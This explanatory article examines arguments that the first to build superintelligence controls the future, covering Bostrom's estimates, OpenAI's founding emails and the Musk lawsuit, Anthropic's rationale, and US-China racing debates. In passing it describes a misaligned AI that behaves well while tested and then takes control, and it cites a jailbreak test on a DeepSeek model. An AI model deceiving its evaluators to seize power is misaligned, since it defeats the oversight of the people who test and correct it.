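# Winner-takes-the-lightcone arguments for racing to AGI

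## What does it mean to say that the first to build superintelligence wins the future?

The winner argument is that whoever first builds superintelligence will control the long-term future, perhaps across every galaxy reachable from Earth, so the right side must get there first. Founders of AI companies have given this as a reason for starting them, and people who want democracies to beat China have used it to argue for speed. Much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed it at Oxford University in the 2000s and 2010s.

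Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some writers use stricter definitions; *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), for example, defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive domain. In this debate, racing means developing AI faster than is advisable on safety grounds alone in order to build it before a rival does. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead, usually measured in months.

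A lead of months could matter a great deal if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of AI labour that developers could run was growing about 25-fold a year when the paper came out, because the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year while the stock of computing hardware for running models grew about 2.5-fold. If that continues until AI research effort matches human research effort, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate, and the paper predicts a century of technological progress in under ten years. At that pace, a six-month lead would be equivalent to five years of progress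 at the old speed. The estimate depends on these trends continuing, and the paper predicts a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. The worry is that a misaligned superintelligence could behave well while its developers test it, then gain power and take control from them.

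In these arguments, the lightcone is the part of the universe that something starting from Earth could ever reach or affect. It has an edge because space is expanding, and light sent from Earth today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts its radius at about 16.6 billion light-years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it contains about 10 billion reachable galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars.

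### How large the prize is

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the value, in potential lives, of a small part of the reachable universe, the Virgo Supercluster. Bostrom took this group of galaxies, which includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He borrowed an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and delay would still forgo more than ten trillion potential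 lives per second.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* counts everything civilisation might reach and raises the total to at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter.

These calculations estimate what physics and known engineering might allow, and treating the result as a prize requires some ethical assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that additional good lives add value, and that a life counts for as much in the far future as now. He argues that weaker versions of these assumptions are enough, as long as some significant part of what is good keeps adding up as the population grows. He limits his estimate to the supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that another civilisation will not have settled parts of it first.

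Bostrom advises utilitarians to maximise the chance that settlement happens at all rather than try to bring it forward, though he acknowledges that the numbers alone seem to be an overwhelming argument for hurry. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could cause or prevent last years or decades. If, for simplicity, the resources stay usable for a billion years and yield value at a steady rate, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. One percentage point of existential risk reduces the expected total by a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay would. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

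By the same calculation, arriving a year sooner would justify at most one ten-millionth of a percentage point of added risk. The expansion of space slightly increases the loss from waiting, because galaxies keep moving out of reach. The formula in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* implies that a year's delay shortens the reachable radius of 16.6 billion light-years by about one light-year, which reduces the reachable volume by roughly one part in five billion.

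Speed is worth almost nothing on Bostrom's valuation, so anyone who accepts it cannot justify racing by the size of the prize and the claim that sooner is better. The case for racing has to rest on who arrives first. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows such a case, because it covers both extinction and outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of life from Earth. A proponent of racing can argue that permanent rule by a tyranny is such an outcome, and that beating the tyrant to superintelligence therefore reduces existential risk. The size of the prize does not settle whether racing removes more risk this way than it adds through haste, because it raises the stakes of both risks.

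The claim that speed is worth little has one respectable exception. Someone might care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and see no loss in lives that never begin. Bostrom grants that such a person should give real weight to speed, since people alive today will benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die, and should balance that against the danger of a catastrophe that kills everybody. This is a serious reason to hurry, but it applies equally whoever builds the technology, so long as the builder shares it. It also doesn't depend on the 10²⁹ potential lives lost with each second of delay, so an appeal to cures for ageing is a separate argument from an appeal to the fate of the galaxies.

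### World domination and the singleton

Bostrom calls what the winner of a race might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He introduced the term in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one, and a faster climb to superintelligence widens that gap. If progress accelerates, a project that started only slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader finishes.

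Grace, an AI researcher who ran the reading group, argues that all copies of an AI together could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies might work for thousands of different owners. She regards that as the usual outcome with new technology. A decisive advantage requires one actor to control the combined capability, which nobody does if everyone can rent the AI.

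Being able to dominate the world is different from having actually brought it under a single authority. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) calls the latter a singleton, defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The idea is broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify, and so would a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

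Bostrom sees advantages in a good singleton, chiefly that it could stop arms races and other contests that leave everybody worse off. He also warns that a bad singleton, unlike a bad state in a world of many states, would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other, which matters for arguments about racing. A country could hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it. A singleton could also form without a race, through agreement among states tired of problems they could not solve separately. Bostrom discusses that route alongside the one in which a single agency gains a decisive lead in AI. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but this does not imply that the first laboratory to build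 superintelligence will found it.

### The argument in seven premises

*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the common short version of the argument: if the United States wants the future to reflect its values, it must develop sufficiently powerful AI before China does. The essay objects that this version leaves several premises unstated. The full winner argument needs seven premises, in which "our side" means whichever country or company is speaking.

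1. Superintelligence is coming soon.
2. A rival is racing for it.
3. A lead in AI can become decisive.
4. Whoever has decisive power can make it permanent.
5. The winner, not the AI, holds the power.
6. The future is much better if our side wins.
7. Racing raises our side's chance of winning by more than it costs in safety.

Therefore our side should race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind most calls to race: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not confers a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who obtains that advantage, and that someone else is racing or likely to. Their list is shorter because they are examining national self-interest. A government that wants only to avoid domination by another need not show that its own victory would be good for the world. That further claim is needed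 to argue that humanity should want the United States, or a particular company, to win, and appeals to the long-term future are nearly always moral arguments of this kind. The longer list also includes permanence because a nation has plenty to fear from even twenty years of subjection, whereas an argument about the fate of 10⁵⁸ lives depends on the outcome being permanent.

The argument for racing depends on each of its premises. Without a rival, the builder can take its time. If leads do not become decisive, coming second is a setback and the loser catches up. If the AI ends up holding the power, it hardly matters which side built it. If the two sides' futures would be about equally good, there is little reason to prefer winning to losing. The premise about safety is different, because a person could accept every premise before it and still conclude that racing is a mistake.

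The premises are also not independent of one another, which makes the argument harder to defend than a quick reading suggests. A sudden intelligence explosion would best support the claim that a lead of months could become decisive, but it would also give developers the least time to find out whether their system is misaligned. It therefore tends to weaken the fifth premise as it strengthens the third. Bostrom's chapter adds to the problem because, in Grace's summary, he expects human groups to be more hesitant than a superintelligence about turning a decisive strategic advantage into a singleton.

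### Three prizes under one name

"Winning" can mean a few years of military superiority, permanent rule on Earth, or control of the reachable universe. People often conflate these. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In the next sentence, he describes authoritarians using it for "world conquest". But the first country to have nuclear weapons did not gain control of the world. The military claim may well be right, but concluding that conquest would follow requires substantial further argument.

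Military superiority for a few years is the easiest of the three to believe in. The leader would have to turn its lead into better weapons, intelligence or industry before the rival catches up, and that prospect is enough to worry a defence ministry. The stakes are grave, but they are those of ordinary great-power politics, and Bostrom's numbers don't apply to them.

To rule Earth permanently, the leader must turn that superiority into a singleton and then into lock-in, where some values or institutions become practically impossible to change for a very long time. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

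Control of the reachable universe requires still more, though one argument holds that it could follow from a temporary lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy falls on Earth. Suppose better technology gave one country 90% of world output. Its technology would eventually reach whatever limits there are, other countries would catch up, and its share would shrink. But if it claimed the solar system's resources while it was ahead, even just in proportion to its output, it would keep 90% of them after losing its technical lead. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could seize more than 90% of the resources.

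Expanding from there to other stars would take less energy than one might think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. It also suggests that a settled star system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to arrive could keep what they take. The probes would need some 30 billion years to reach most of the available galaxies.

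The winner would "control" most of the lightcone only in an unusual sense, through the values and instructions it put in its probes before they left. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* shows that colonies founded beyond a certain distance could never get a signal back to the home galaxy, because the space between would expand too fast. The home galaxy could not govern those colonies or even learn that they existed.

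## How did AI companies use the argument to justify their founding?

Most of the people who founded AI companies because of the winner-takes-the-lightcone argument said they wanted to keep someone else from controlling superintelligence. But that meant building AGI before their rivals did, and they soon had to ask who would control it if they succeeded.

The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted an early version of the plan. It aimed to build a "friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are good for humanity, before anybody less careful built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could improve itself to become superintelligent and to decide what happened afterwards. The case for the plan rested almost entirely on this expectation, since it is hard to see why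 a handful of programmers should attempt such a thing unless the first system settles the future. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, partly so that nobody would have a motive to fight over whose values went into it. He did not intend the programmers to rule anyone. MIRI has since abandoned the plan and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

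### Someone other than Google

OpenAI began with an email from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and became one of OpenAI's founders. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court documents.

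Altman's email contained the first two premises of the winner argument, that the technology is coming and that a rival is working on it. He also hinted at the sixth, that the future goes better if someone other than the rival wins, but gave no reason for it. He did not mention decisive leads or permanent control. His argument did not need them at this stage, because it would work just as well for someone who merely disliked one company owning an important technology.

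A month later Altman wrote that the project should aim to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future because it spread power out. Although the aim of being first was to spread power, the same email, which appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, proposed that five people govern the project. They were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology entrepreneurs, and they would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it.

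In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought two years before, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. This comes much closer than Altman's email to the claim that the first to build AGI will rule everybody else. But the phrase is Musk's description of a competitor, and he offered no evidence that anyone at DeepMind held such a view. He was replying to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, who had asked how much OpenAI should offer recruits, and he told Brockman to offer more.

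OpenAI's remedy did not fit this fear very well. In answers he drafted for a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman said that many AI agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. If so, a lead would not be decisive, and there would have been much less reason to worry about DeepMind building AGI first. But if the first system gained a lead that nobody could close, giving everyone else a weaker one would not protect anyone.

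Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had already discussed part of this problem in January 2016, after a correspondent warned Musk that sharing AI openly might increase the danger. Sutskever argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps someone unscrupulous who owns a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less of its science as AGI came closer, while still sharing the benefits. This left OpenAI with the plan in Altman's June email, to reach AGI first and distribute the benefits afterwards, which depends on the winner keeping a promise that nobody could enforce.

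### Who would control OpenAI's AGI?

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. On that view, keeping Google from controlling AGI now required beating Google decisively. In July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough money they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

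In the same month, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project, but gave no date for the last step. OpenAI (2024) published these messages during its legal fight with Musk, so it had a reason to be selective about which ones it released.

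The founders then negotiated over who would run the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own a majority of the shares. He told Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve people, or perhaps sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter that applied the winner argument to OpenAI itself. They wrote that the goal of OpenAI was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Like Musk, they worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, so they told Musk it was a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much absolute control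 mattered to him. They also did not accept his assurance that they could always leave, because once OpenAI was on track to AGI the company would matter much more than any individual. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected with his political goals. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over, and he left the board the following February.

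The claim about control was important to this letter. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not seriously thought through what success would mean because doing so had seemed hubristic. When they did think it through, they risked losing their main funder. They were asking who on their own side would be in charge, a question left out of versions of the argument that say only "our side must win".

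Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and each man gave his recollection of these talks at the trial in spring 2026. Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly on the belief that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). According to Altman, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman also testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

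According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance". He said he had been open to a for-profit arm as long as its profits were capped and it ceased to exist once someone had figured out AGI.

Both men had a great deal of money at stake and were describing conversations from almost a decade earlier, so the emails are better evidence of what they thought at the time. They agreed that the founders' stated purpose was to prevent concentrated control, but each accused the other of wanting that control.

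The court never decided between them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reports that the case is now going to appeal.

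### A promise to stop competing

Brockman suggested that winning might not be worth the risk. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote to Musk in January 2018. He wanted OpenAI to adopt the outlook of "better red than dead", a Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race to AGI. Brockman was saying that the seventh premise of the winner argument, about how much racing reduces safety, could be false.

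A few months later, in April 2018, OpenAI published a version of this in its Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI (2019) repeated the commitment to investors, saying that it would merge with such an organisation even if this reduced or eliminated their payouts, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety.

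The clause contradicts the idea that OpenAI itself has to win. But it doesn't restrain racing against the kind of rival that the winner argument is about. Someone who believed in 2015 that DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world would not have thought DeepMind shared their values, so the clause would have left them free to race it. The Charter also describes only a single project getting close to AGI, and gives little guidance if several are close at once.

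OpenAI formally retained the promise when it restructured in October 2025, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He doesn't expect the promise to lead to a merger with Anthropic, OpenAI's best-known safety-minded rival.

### The light cone and the profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise the billions of dollars it needed. It capped investors' returns, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI negotiated the cap with each later investor. Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple, according to the LessWrong post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

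In a 2019 interview, Altman justified limiting investors' returns by saying that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Taken literally, this is a good argument for a cap, which fixes the most an investor can receive however much the company acquires. Without one, a shareholder with one percent of a company that acquired the ten billion or so reachable galaxies would be entitled to a hundred million of them.

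However, OpenAI could justify the cap without appealing to the lightcone. In its announcement, the company claimed only that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, which was reason enough to decide in advance who would get the rest. The original motive was also practical. In a reply drafted for Musk in 2022, OpenAI's side explained that it had needed a great deal of capital and had seen no other way to raise it while still being able to "give the AGI to humanity". Altman's remark was an aside about why OpenAI's own investors should not own the winnings, and he gave no reason in it for OpenAI to race.

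OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the cap and move to ordinary shares. The company said the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many great AGI companies (quoted in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives).

If there are going to be many successful AGI companies, as OpenAI concedes here, then coming first does not bring control of the future, and the fear that led to OpenAI's founding was at least partly mistaken. The explanation is also an odd reason to drop the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI could have kept a cap as insurance, set so high that it would affect investors only if the company took over the world, and it would have cost them nothing otherwise.

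In OpenAI's defence, the actual cap was much lower than that. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached 100 times their money by the spring of 2025, when it was worth $300 billion. (This ignores the dilution of their stakes by later investors.) The cap had begun to limit returns that a very successful technology company might produce, which are far smaller than the value of the lightcone. This explains why OpenAI would want to raise the cap, but not why it needed to abolish it.

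The change matters most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale that Altman imagined. Under the caps, the nonprofit's share would have grown with OpenAI's value. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that investors could have received at most about $272 billion, though Mowshowitz thinks this was too low. By that estimate, investors could have claimed roughly 27% of OpenAI if it were worth $1 trillion, and less than 1% if it were worth $30 trillion. Under the new structure, the nonprofit owns 26% and gets more only if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

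Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but sees no reason why OpenAI had to lift the cap for existing investors. Olson argues that investors who can earn unlimited returns will press OpenAI to release AI systems faster and with less caution.

The nonprofit still appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Mowshowitz thinks these provisions are about as good as anyone could have hoped for and, if they last, matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. But he doubts they will be used much, because nearly the same people sit on both boards.

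Altman still had the older worry in August 2026, when he said in an interview that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

### Anthropic and the safer competitor

Seven former senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It also argues that some safety research can only be done on the most capable models.

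This claim is weaker than the winner argument and easier to defend. It requires Anthropic to be close enough to the front to study dangerous systems and to influence how other companies and governments behave. Anthropic does not have to finish first, and the claim does not require a lead to be decisive or control to be permanent. The aim is to gain influence rather than to win control or, strictly speaking, to deny it to someone else, and the argument does not depend on the fate of the galaxies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made much stronger claims about leads and power in his essays on China.

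Competitors' progress determines where the frontier is, so a company that has to stay there must speed up whenever they do. This is racing, even if the company doesn't want to win. Anthropic's rationale therefore still depends on the seventh premise, because the good the company does at the frontier has to exceed the harm it does by speeding up the race.

### Did each founding add a competitor?

Critics object that every company founded to make the race safer has added another competitor to it. OpenAI's emails provide some evidence of this. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.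 The founding team got an extra $100,000 each the next day. By the end of 2018 Musk was telling the others to raise billions of dollars a year or give up. Such bidding draws people and money into a field, though this doesn't prove that AGI will arrive sooner because OpenAI exists.

The companies reply, as Altman did at the start, that AGI will be built anyway. If so, staying out would not prevent AGI, but joining in could still bring it sooner or make other developers less careful. A founder therefore also has to claim that adding a careful developer at the front improves the outcome by more than the extra competition worsens it. That could be right, since a careful newcomer might add little speed to a field that Google was already funding generously, and might find safety methods that everyone then adopts. But the founding emails contain no estimate of either effect.

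Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the objection at the 2026 trial, where he testified as an expert witness paid by Musk's lawyers. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he said that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. Founders use this premise to justify joining the race. But Russell also said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, which is a reason not to join it.

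Musk helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, then fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI in 2023 to compete with it. Out of the jury's hearing, the judge pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. At the time of the trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's new parent, SpaceX, were all preparing to sell shares to the public.

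## How does the argument run when the rival is China?

People who want the United States to beat China to superintelligence rarely mention other galaxies. Some claim that the leader would have military superiority for a number of years, and others that an authoritarian leader could make its rule on Earth permanent. Either prospect is enough to alarm a government. Several also argue that a lead helps with safety, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

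### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because at the pace he expects, two or three years would bring 20 or 30 years' worth of ordinary progress. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough. He also thinks the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

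Aschenbrenner's claim about the United States concerns military superiority, while his claim about permanent rule concerns dictators. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but a dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots programmed to obey, and use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he fears this not just because "our values are better", but because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants societies to stay able to notice their mistakes and change course. This is a more careful version of the sixth premise than most, because it doesn't require Americans to be wiser than anyone else. But it makes an American victory worth having only if the winner leaves societies able to change course, and he admits that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it.

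Aschenbrenner's argument about safety depends on the length of the lead. He argues that a country two years ahead can use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, while a country two months ahead has no room to stop and check its systems. In his account, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons. He thinks a treaty before then would be too unstable, because if a few months can be decisive, either side could gain everything by cheating. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has also argued for using an American lead to buy time for safety.

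A developer with no close rival has more time for testing, but its lead makes anyone safer only if it gives up some of that lead to do safety work. Aschenbrenner's military argument makes this hard to do. If a lead of months could decide who dominates the world, a president would be reluctant to spend six of them on safety research, especially without knowing how far behind China was.

How the leader gets its two-year lead also matters. Developing AI faster lengthens the lead but leaves less time for safety work. Keeping secrets from Chinese spies, which Aschenbrenner considers urgent, lengthens the lead without speeding anyone up. Someone who opposes racing can therefore agree with much of his advice.

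### The entente strategy and the "suicide race"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would first seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the technology's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer than competing with a stronger opponent.

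Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", named after the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have no serious competitor. The strategy begins with temporary superiority, but "eternal" implies permanence on Earth. A coalition that anyone can join on its terms is a much more attractive winner than a single state. It might still become a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it acted as one and nobody could refuse to join.

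Amodei (2025) recommended part of the strategy to the incoming Trump administration in a co-written *Wall Street Journal* article, which called for active development at home and strong export controls. The article predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering.

A year later, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) put more weight on what would happen if the wrong side won. It describes "powerful AI" as a system of that ability which can run in millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei fears that a government could use such systems to build a "global totalitarian dictatorship", with swarms of armed drones, propaganda that manipulates people's behaviour, and surveillance of everything anybody says or does. China worries him most because it is an autocracy that already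 runs a high-tech surveillance state, though he grants that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer. In this version of the argument, the reason for seeking a lead is to prevent someone else from gaining permanent rule on Earth.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the entente strategy a delusion soon after Amodei proposed it. Tegmark thinks that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, in which case both sides lose whoever gets there first. He calls this a suicide race, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He wants each government instead to forbid its own companies to build AGI until they can show that they can control it, and to develop AI tools for particular purposes in the meantime. He expects governments to do this out of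 self-interest, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants to hand power to a machine.

Tegmark disputes the fifth premise, that the winner and not the AI will hold the power. If he is right, the entente strategy fails however bad a Chinese victory would be. Amodei's position depends on his belief that careful developers can make the risk of losing control small enough. In a sequel to his September essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wrote that it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Tegmark disagree mainly about how soon anyone will be able to control AGI, and facts about the Chinese Communist Party can't settle that question.

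Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because a government will forbid AGI out of self-interest only if it shares his view of the danger. A government that believes it can control the system will see its rival's ban as an opportunity. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreeing with Amodei about export controls but objecting to his aggressively adversarial framing and his commitment to racing.

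### A race without a finish line

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition could go. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls, helps other countries adopt American AI, and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheaper, and widely used by China's armed forces and in poorer countries.

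Anthropic makes much the same argument about safety as Aschenbrenner, that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they don't show that American companies could control a superintelligence.

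When the rival is China, the prize is the power to shape "values, rules, and norms", along with military and economic advantages. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. This drops a large part of the winner-takes-all argument, because the side that is behind can recover if the contest never ends. Yet Anthropic also describes 2026 as probably the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. It reconciles the two claims by arguing that an early lead in chips grows into a lasting lead in AI, because more computing power lets a developer run more experiments, which yield better algorithms.

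Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, since distillation lets competitors copy its products cheaply. But none of the policies requires American laboratories to develop AI faster. They would hold China back or spread American AI abroad, and a government could adopt all of them while slowing its own companies.

### What American officials say the race is for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for racing more plainly than any of these essays. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain.

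The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is a more ordinary prize than the lightcone. The plan compares this with winning the space race. That comparison weakens any reading of the plan as promising more, because the Soviet Union survived for 22 years after Americans landed on the Moon.

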